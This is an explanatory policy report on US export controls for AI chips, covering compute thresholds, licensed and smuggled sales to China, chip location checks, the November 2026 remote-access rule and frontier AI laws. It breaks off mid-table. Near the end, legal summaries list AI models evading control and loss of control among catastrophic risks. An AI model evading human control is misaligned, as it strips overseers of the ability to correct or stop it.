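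The rule also required American citizens and companies to get a licence before helping to develop or produce advanced chips in China, even if they could not tell what the chips were for. Sellers needed a licence for certain chipmaking equipment, since China could otherwise have made the chips itself. Much of that equipment comes from the Netherlands and Japan, and Washington negotiated with both governments to align their controls with its own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). This is the chokepoint effect that Farrell and Newman described, except that part of the hub is outside the United States.

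### How a chip comes under control

In 2022 BIS set two thresholds, and a chip needed a licence only if it reached both. The first was a processing performance of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of the numbers involved. Multiplying by the bit length makes the figures comparable, because a chip can usually handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The second was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 reached both thresholds, because it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

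Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market. They did AI arithmetic as fast as the originals, but Nvidia cut the speed of their links to other chips to 400 gigabytes per second. Slower links make it harder to train one model across thousands of chips, though engineers can partly work around them. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

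In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition on links, so any chip scoring at least 4,800 needed a licence. It also began to count performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Otherwise a designer could have split one large chip into several small ones, each scoring below 4,800, and sold them together. A chip scoring at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. A second tier covered weaker chips with a score of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

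Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fitted just below these limits. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second on a chip of 814 square millimetres, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368 and its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.9. It missed the second tier by about 1%. The H20 is much slower than an H100 for training but well suited to inference. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory to produce each word of an answer, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. The H20 came with fast stacked memory called high-bandwidth memory, which BIS restricted only in December 2024.

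BIS can also control a chip without changing any threshold. Under the 2022 rule, it may tell a single company that a particular sale needs a licence because the goods might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. It can do this orally if written notice follows within two working days. In April 2025, Nvidia disclosed that the government had imposed a licence requirement on the H20.

An exporter with a controlled chip first checks where it is going and who will use it. Buyers that the US government considers a security risk may be on its Entity List, and exports to them face further restrictions. Officials from five departments maintain the list. They can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one, so a wrongful listing is harder to correct than a wrongful omission. The exporter then applies for a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which in 2022 reviewed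 most applications for China with a presumption of denial. Companies in China with headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries could get a case-by-case review for some items. BIS expected the new chip controls to bring about 1,600 extra applications a year.

After a sale, American officials can visit the buyer to check that the chips are where they should be, but the Congressional Research Service notes that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China. Much of the checking therefore falls to the seller. The seller's liability depends largely on what it knew about the final use, which gives it some reason not to ask too many questions. BIS has tried to counter this by publishing lists of "red flags" that a seller has to look into.

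The threshold is far lower for the most restricted destinations. For countries such as Iran and North Korea, the 2022 rule covered chips performing 8 trillion operations per second or exchanging data at 150 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm Covington (2022). An H100 performs about 250 times that many operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic.

### From worldwide quotas to deals over single chips

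The AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious version of the controls, never took full effect. BIS issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have created a worldwide licensing system, mainly to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power through third countries. The rule exempted the United States and 18 close partners, and set a presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea. For most other countries, it limited the total computing power that each company could install in each country, with an easier route for data centres that BIS had approved in advance.

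The Diffusion Rule also applied to model weights that the developer kept private and had trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would take 100,000 H100s about a month. In Sastry and colleagues' terms, the rule was allocation on a global scale, because Washington would have decided roughly how much AI capacity most countries could have.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. The Commerce Department argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. A country under a quota has a reason to look for another supplier, although in early 2025 no other supplier was of comparable size. In July the administration published an AI Action Plan that promoted exports of American chips, models and software to allies. The Congressional Research Service points out that rescinding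 the rule also removed the planned limits on Chinese access to computing centres in third countries.

Policy on sales to China itself changed direction within months. In April 2025, BIS required a licence for Nvidia's H20. By August it had agreed to grant one, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump. In return, the government was to receive 15% of the proceeds. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308. The deals raised a legal problem because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and a federal statute forbids BIS to charge a fee for a licence. Former officials also objected that the government was trading a national security decision for money.

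The US government traded other export controls for concessions from China. In May 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed a licence for Chinese sales, and in July it withdrew the requirement after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. China had used its own chokepoint, the supply of those magnets, as leverage. The US justifies its chip controls by citing weapons and surveillance, and such bargains make that justification harder for both allies and China to believe. They also show how an administration could misuse the power to grant licences, since a company that needs one has good reason to please whoever decides.

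Chinese officials raised security concerns about the H20, and by September 2025 they had in effect blacklisted the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for China.

The next concession was much larger. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers if it paid 25% of the proceeds to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) describes the H200 as Nvidia's second-best AI chip. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100, which BIS had controlled since 2022, and has faster memory. Its score under the 2023 formula is more than six times the H20's. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with a case-by-case review. The trade publication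 PYMNTS lists caps on volume, testing inside the United States and a 25% tariff among the conditions. Bringing the chips into the country for testing seems to have let the government charge an import tariff instead of an export tax, which is forbidden.

Nvidia then shipped $2.4 billion of data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in its fiscal third quarter of 2026, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that government documents show approvals of very large sales to Chinese companies. Nvidia stopped the shipments in November, the same week Washington announced a new rule on rented computing power. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, told the Global Times that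 the United States eases its controls for a while and then revokes the licences.

### Chips that reached China without a licence

Many restricted chips have reached China illegally. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that these include Nvidia chips that need more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity in total. At about 1.25 kilowatts per chip, that would run about 1.2 million H100s, roughly the computing power that Anthropic was using in December 2025. Newer chips do more work per kilowatt, so the total computing power of the smuggled chips may be higher.

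Outsiders cannot check most of the data behind that total. Nanos and colleagues also give a smaller figure of at least about $11 billion in 2026, based on public trade statistics. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sends them. The customs category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. The machines' average price is around $400,000, far above that of an ordinary server, so Nanos and colleagues infer that many of them contain AI chips. This seems to be reasonable evidence that the trade is large, but it cannot support a precise count.

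Even the smaller figure averages nearly $2.8 billion a quarter, more than the licensed Hopper sales in Nvidia's third quarter. In a single case in March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that draws on NBC.

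Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted, but on 3 December 2026 he told the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written testimony, he said he believed that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). Some senators blamed the government as well. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why it had let Nvidia put profits ahead of security (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

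Nvidia has better records of its own sales than anyone else, so its chief executive's admission is good evidence. It also shows a limit of relying on the chip designer as a point of control, since Nvidia does not automatically learn where a chip goes after the first sale.

### Delay or substitution

American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones. Five American owners held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so all Chinese owners together held at most 29%, not counting smuggled chips, and probably much less. In an incomplete Epoch AI survey of known AI clusters from May 2025, about three quarters of the computing power was in the United States and 15% was in China.

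The gap between models is narrower than that ratio might suggest. Epoch AI found in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. If training compute doubles every six months, as it did until 2023, a fivefold difference equals roughly fourteen months of growth (2.3 doublings). The comparison is crude because it assumes that both countries put the same share of their compute into their largest training runs. But it suggests that Chinese developers have made up part of the deficit in other ways, such as more efficient methods, published research and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

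It is hard to say how much of the gap the controls caused. American companies had more money and larger data centres before 2022, and they would presumably have led anyway. The controls clearly did not stop people from using Chinese models. FDD Action's *Secure Line Readout* (2026) puts Chinese models' share of the text that AI models process worldwide at about 1% in 2025 and 30% in 2026. FDD Action is an advocacy group that favours tighter controls, so it has some interest in showing that China is catching up.

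Critics argue that the controls mainly help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers by giving them customers who would have preferred Nvidia. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes how Chinese companies buy older types of chips from domestic suppliers as a hedge against future restrictions. It also cites a projection by the market researcher TrendForce that domestic suppliers would have 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the restrictions had cut the company's share of the Chinese market nearly in half.

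Market share is a poor measure of substitution, however. If China buys 80 foreign chips and 20 domestic ones, and the United States blocks 60 of the foreign ones, the domestic share rises from 20% to 50% without any Chinese factory making one more chip. Buyers get 40 chips instead of 100. A rising share can therefore reflect rapid growth at Huawei, a severe shortage, or both. Huawei's chips were also not all a purely domestic achievement. BIS concluded in May 2025 that the company had developed its Ascend AI chips in violation of American controls.

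The critics' better argument is that export controls push Chinese developers away from Nvidia's software. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and moving to other hardware takes time. Few Chinese developers had a reason to switch while they could buy Nvidia's chips. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, told the Global Times that developers would now invest in adapting their software to domestic chips, and that Nvidia's advantage would weaken once their models ran reliably on them. Such a change is hard to reverse, because developers who have switched have less need to return. Huang makes a related argument for sales, that America is best served if the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology.

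Supporters reply that China was going to replace American chips anyway. In 2014, eight years before the controls on AI chips, its government adopted a policy of building a leading semiconductor industry by 2030. American exports helped build that industry. The Congressional Research Service reports that sales of American chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014 to $6.8 billion in 2021, then fell to $4.2 billion in 2024. It adds that Chinese policy restricts foreign firms' access to the market as domestic firms become more capable. If so, selling more chips would keep China dependent for a few more years at most. In *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to a House committee, McGuire calls controls on chips and chipmaking equipment one of the most powerful tools the United States has in its technological competition with China.

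Chen, the Chinese expert who predicts a move to domestic software, also gives some of the best evidence that the controls still hurt. He thinks the H20s and H200s already in China could sustain companies' current operations for six to twelve months. He says domestic chips from Huawei and Cambricon can already do much of the work of running finished models, and in June 2026 China Mobile and Huawei tested such a system on a live telephone network. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together reliably for months. FDD Action identifies three bottlenecks in chip production: high-bandwidth memory, the packaging that joins memory to processors, and the processors themselves.

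Both claims seem partly right, but about different uses of the chips. The controls have probably slowed the training of the largest Chinese models, while substitutes have advanced faster in inference, where a slower or less well-connected chip can be adequate. Repeated policy changes may have weakened both effects that Washington could hope for. Chinese companies could stockpile American chips whenever sales were open, and each new restriction gave them another reason not to rely on getting more.

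### Chips that prove where they are

Diversion would be harder if a regulator could check where a chip was after its sale. The leading proposal is to estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a message. Satellite positioning is poorly suited to the task because its signals are weak inside a data centre and easy to fake.

1. A trusted operator sets up a server at a known place, such as Singapore.
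2. The server sends the chip a new random number and records the time.
3. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware, and sends the signature back.
4. The server records the time of arrival and checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has registered for that chip. Because the number is new, nobody could have prepared the answer in advance.
5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

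Light in glass fibre covers about 200,000 km a second, and the message has to go there and back:

maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is usually shorter, since cables do not run straight and signing takes time. Southern China is almost 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a Singapore server this quickly is not in China. The test is harder to use from Taipei, which is less than 200 km from the Chinese coast, because the chip would have to answer in well under 2 milliseconds to rule out China. Several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

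A fast reply proves that a chip is near, but a slow one may be due to network congestion rather than distance. The regulator would need a policy for chips that reply late or never, including those of honest customers who keep their computers off the internet for security. The test also assumes that the secret key never leaves the chip. If someone could copy it, another device near the server could reply in the chip's place. The distance limit also depends on the speed of the signal. Radio travels through air at nearly 300,000 km a second, so a regulator who wanted to allow for radio links would have to treat a 10-millisecond reply as proof only that the chip is within 1,500 km.

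The test shows an outside party which chips a customer has and roughly where they are, and regular checks could also show when the customer moves them or turns them off. Some companies and governments would consider this information sensitive. The test reveals little about the customer's work, since it sends no data from the model. It also adds a security risk, because any code that handles secret keys and responds to outside messages is a new target for attackers.

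Many buyers are more worried about remote shut-off. A chip that only reports its location keeps working even if it is somewhere it isn't allowed to be. A stricter design would require the chip to have a new signed permit every few weeks, and the chip would stop or slow down without one. This would give the chip designer, or the government behind it, the kind of control that a cloud company has over the chips it rents out. They could disable smuggled chips, but they could also disable an ally's data centres in a trade dispute, as could a thief who obtained the signing key. Nvidia argued publicly in 2025 against building such kill switches into its chips. That July, China's internet regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20 and cited American proposals for tracking. Location checks may therefore reduce smuggling but also give foreign buyers another reason to prefer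 Huawei.

The industry has given mixed accounts of whether chip tracking is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill that would impose them, said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia's existing Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country they are in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Sputnik reports that three companies that wrote to Congress in favour of the bill develop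 location technology themselves, so some supporters also have an interest in the outcome.

The bill, the Chip Security Act, dates from May 2025. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. Commerce could choose the timing test or settle for periodic inspections or statements from the companies. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal training, points out that "periodic" need not mean unannounced, and that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. The law could therefore take effect without requiring any chip to verify its location automatically.

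In July 2026 members of Congress moved to add the bill and two others to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the Match Act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. By 9 December all three were in the House's final version of the defence bill, and Congress seemed likely to pass them within days (The Business Times, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). If Commerce takes the full year, the tracking requirement will begin around the end of 2027. That will be too late to track chips already in China, and the requirement will not stop Chinese companies from renting legally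 installed chips in data centres over the internet.

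## The November 2026 US rule on rented computing power

A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced Nvidia chip may still be able to rent one. For example, the chip goes legally to a data centre in Malaysia, and engineers in Beijing use it over the internet. Until 19 November 2026, American export controls covered the shipment of chips but not their rental.

The gap came from an opinion about what counts as an export, issued before anyone was renting thousands of chips to train a language model. In January 2009 BIS advised that its rules did not apply to companies providing computing capacity over the internet, and it repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

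The first chip controls stopped iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company, from buying Nvidia's A100, but it could still rent the chip through third parties, according to CSIS's *Addressing Gaps in U.S. Export Controls*. By 2026 large data centres in Malaysia had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Parekh, who writes a technology newsletter, argues that this was mostly a system the US government had chosen. Commerce Department guidance from earlier in 2026 supports his view. The department said it would enforce licence requirements on chips going to Chinese companies' operations outside China, but it did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*.

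### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Banks have to verify who their customers are, partly because a government cannot check every payment itself. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a similar duty for cloud companies that rent out large amounts of compute. They pointed out that a government could then limit a customer's compute use or have the service suspended. They wanted a threshold that would change with the technology, so that the checks would apply to frontier developers but not to most customers.

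Heim and colleagues developed the idea in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024). They proposed that cloud companies protect the models on their machines from theft, keep records, verify what customers do, and act against those who break the rules. They argue that cloud companies can learn how much compute a customer has used, and for what type of work, mostly from information they already have. This would ease the worry that verification means reading customers' data.

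The bill shows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the amount of computation. How the customer uses the hardware indicates the type of work. A large training run usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging data. Inference for the public tends to rise and fall with the time of day and runs on smaller groups of chips. Payment details and company records help identify the customer.

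None of this shows what a model is for, because training a model to design medicines can look much like training one to write malware. A customer can also hide the size of a project by dividing it among several cloud companies, each of which sees only its own part.

BIS proposed a version of these checks in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The identity checks were based on an executive order that Donald Trump had signed in January 2021, and the AI reports were based on one that Joe Biden signed in 2023. BIS had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's order and so removed the basis for the AI reports.

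Customer checks then returned as part of the chip controls. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 came with a warning that a cloud company could be aiding a violation if a customer trained a model on its machines and exported the model without a licence. Cloud companies were to ask such customers about their plans, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that when BIS opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China a year later, it made licences conditional on buyers vetting their own customers to prevent unauthorised remote use of the chips. The November rule extended such checks to data centres around the world.

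### What the rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the rule runs to 132 pages and that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 law to skip the usual notice. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

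The main part covers data centres that will supply significant compute to companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are more than twenty such countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The data centre itself can be in any foreign country. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a licence if they know that the chips are for such a data centre. BIS will decide each application case by case, which is milder than the presumption of denial it once applied to most chip exports to China.

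The rule controls remote access indirectly, through a licence that still attaches to the chip, although AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises it as treating remote access as an export. If a data centre bought its chips for local customers and later starts supplying significant compute to a Chinese AI company, the change of use requires a licence. This applies even if the data centre's owner had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not remove the licence requirement, however small their share of the server's value.

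Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. A Singapore company with a parent in Beijing counts as Chinese, and so does a Chinese company's German subsidiary. Egan and Heim proposed this know-your-customer duty so that the government would learn of risky AI development by anyone, whereas the rule mainly concerns where a customer's owner is based.

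Data centres that were already supplying significant compute to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". This threat gives BIS influence over foreign operators with no American business of their own, because they will need more chips and have few other places to buy them.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop or videos on a social network. BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption lets cloud companies keep some large Chinese customers, but it is hard to police because the same chips can train a language model. An operator would have to trust the customer's description or look for the patterns of use that Heim and colleagues describe.

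The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor. Companies that are headquartered in the US or have an American ultimate parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter reports the shipments. The exemption does not seem to apply to the data-centre control, so an American cloud company in Malaysia would still need a licence to supply significant compute to a Chinese AI company.

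The rule also closes a possible way around the controls through chip factories. A factory outside China must already presume that an advanced processor it makes is a restricted AI chip unless it can show otherwise, for example with evidence that the chip has too few transistors. The new rule gives the factory fewer ways to show this when the chip's designer lacks American approval and either the designer or its parent company is based in certain countries. Without this change, a Chinese company might have used an office in another country to order an AI chip of its own design from a factory in Taiwan.

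Finally, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

### Working out whether a data centre needs a licence

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses to score single chips. Nvidia's H200 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The threshold is therefore about 758 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832).

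Suppose a company in Osaka has 2,000 H200s and three customers.

| Customer | Ultimate parent's headquarters | H200s rented | Performance that counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Japan | 1,200 | 0 |
| Singapore start-up building a chatbot | Shanghai | 300 | 4.75 million |
| Japanese subsidiary of an online shop | Hangzhou | 500 | 7.92 million |

The two Chinese-owned customers together have 12.67 million, so the operator needs a licence if it has to add their totals. The rule refers to "an entity" in one place and "companies" elsewhere, so a cautious operator would add them. If the online shop uses its chips only to recommend products, they presumably don't count, and the remaining 4.75 million is well under the limit. Otherwise the operator could get just below the limit by taking back 43 chips.

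A second site could change the answer because, according to Morrison Foerster, data centres count as one if a network lets them share resources and balance work as a unified whole. If the Osaka company had such a link to a site in Tokyo where another Chinese company rented 500 chips, those chips would count too. The firm advises companies with several sites to consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

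The threshold is low compared with what frontier training requires. At 40% of peak speed, 758 H200s would take about ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. But a cluster of that size could train a useful model. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H800, so 758 H200s could have done the work in about five months. A higher threshold would also have made it easier to assemble a large amount of compute from several suppliers.

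That remains possible on a smaller scale. A Chinese developer could rent 757 H200s from each of twenty unconnected companies and have more than 15,000 in total. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train a single large model but would matter much less for inference, because each site could run its own copies of a model. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them overseas. The threshold leaves some room for this.

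Shortly before the rule, Nvidia had set a looser limit. It required its overseas cloud partners to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. If the quota applied to chips, a partner with 100,000 H200s could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, compared with 757 without a licence under the rule.

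### The first weeks

Suppliers seem to have reacted well before the February deadline. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not deliver machines already on order. Nanos and colleagues add that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused related loans. AIAIAI.FYI cites the firm's estimate that cloud business worth $12.58 billion had been delayed or cancelled. These accounts are mostly second-hand and cover about two weeks. Some of the delayed business may resume once companies have licences, so the figure is not yet a good measure of how much compute Chinese developers will lose.

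The reaction suggests that the rule affects more companies than its wording covers. A bank or server maker that cannot tell whether a project will need a licence may avoid the project, so even a small local cloud company with no Chinese customers could lose its financing or servers.

Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) raises three problems with the rule, which are the choice of countries, enforcement capacity and the cost of compliance. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore's government responded that the country was a trusted business hub with a strong rule of law and did not condone companies using their association with it to evade other countries' laws. Malaysia also said it would not let itself be used to get around export controls.

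The American case for including Singapore and Malaysia rests partly on Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Singapore has investigated whether someone falsely declared the destination of servers sent through Singapore to Malaysia, and that Malaysia is investigating whether chips were re-exported. This is a reason to check shipments through both countries more closely, but it does not explain the choice of Brazil.

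The exemption for American companies makes the country list more contentious. Microsoft can bring chips into Malaysia without the new country licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply and wait. The government can argue that American companies are easier for it to supervise and punish, but the exemption also favours them in five growing markets. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or further chip controls. A future administration could use the same powers to press a country over an unrelated dispute.

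The Megaspeed case also gives some reason to doubt BIS can enforce the rule quickly. The Commerce Department began investigating the company in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal inquiry. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid upsetting relations with China. If so, more inspectors would not have solved the problem. Under the new rule, BIS will need to judge the ownership and use of data centres in many countries, and it will depend heavily on operators, who lose money when they turn a customer away.

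BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. The rule came out on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia to meet Xi Jinping. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that he often takes or threatens action on technology before such meetings. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The 2025 bargain over chip-design software and rare earth magnets gives Beijing reason to think this rule is negotiable too.

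The rule could also win Huawei customers outside China, because a foreign data centre that wants Chinese tenants could install Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The risk is probably small for now because Huawei cannot make enough advanced chips even for China, but it will grow if Huawei's production grows. If a Chinese developer moves its work back to China, no company answerable to Washington could see how much compute it uses or cut it off.

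BIS replies that the rule is "a logical extension of existing controls", since Chinese companies already needed a licence to receive the same chips. It argues that rented chips can train and run models for weapons development and cyber-espionage, and says the United States still wants the world to adopt American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the rule as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The consistency argument is hard to dispute, because a ban on buying chips achieves much less if the same company can rent them by the thousand.

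According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the rule makes contestable assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could reasonably object if BIS now treated those arrangements as violations.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The rule still leaves one large gap, because Chinese companies may build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, as Nanos and colleagues point out. A chip that stays in the country where its owner bought it has not been exported, so an export rule does not cover it.

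The Remote Access Security Act would extend BIS's authority to foreign persons' use of controlled technology through the internet or a cloud service, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. BIS could then require a licence for the access itself, without having to identify a shipment or a change of use. That could bring rentals from American data centres under control, and would put the bureau's power over cloud services on firmer legal ground. It would also give the bureau more scope for abuse, since a future administration could restrict access for customers in many more countries without blocking any chip exports.

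The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026. Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons are sponsoring the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill still needs the Senate's approval and the president's signature. It was not among the three chip bills that members of Congress moved to add to the annual defence bill in July. If it does not become law before the present Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

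## Laws that apply only to the largest AI developers

Export controls govern who can buy or rent advanced chips. Three other laws apply to the companies that use those chips to train the largest models: the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Each identifies these developers mainly by how much compute they used for training, and requires them to plan for the worst harms their models could cause and to report serious incidents.

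### What the laws require

The AI Act sets two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. All of them must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These risks include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The provider must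 then notify the Commission, but it can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

California's threshold is ten times higher. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does about the risk. When it releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It must also send the state regular summaries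 of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, including any it has not released.

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

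New York's law is now nearly the same as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 but objected that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's thresholds and most of its wording. But it sets a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents, and it creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can add reporting requirements.

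| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
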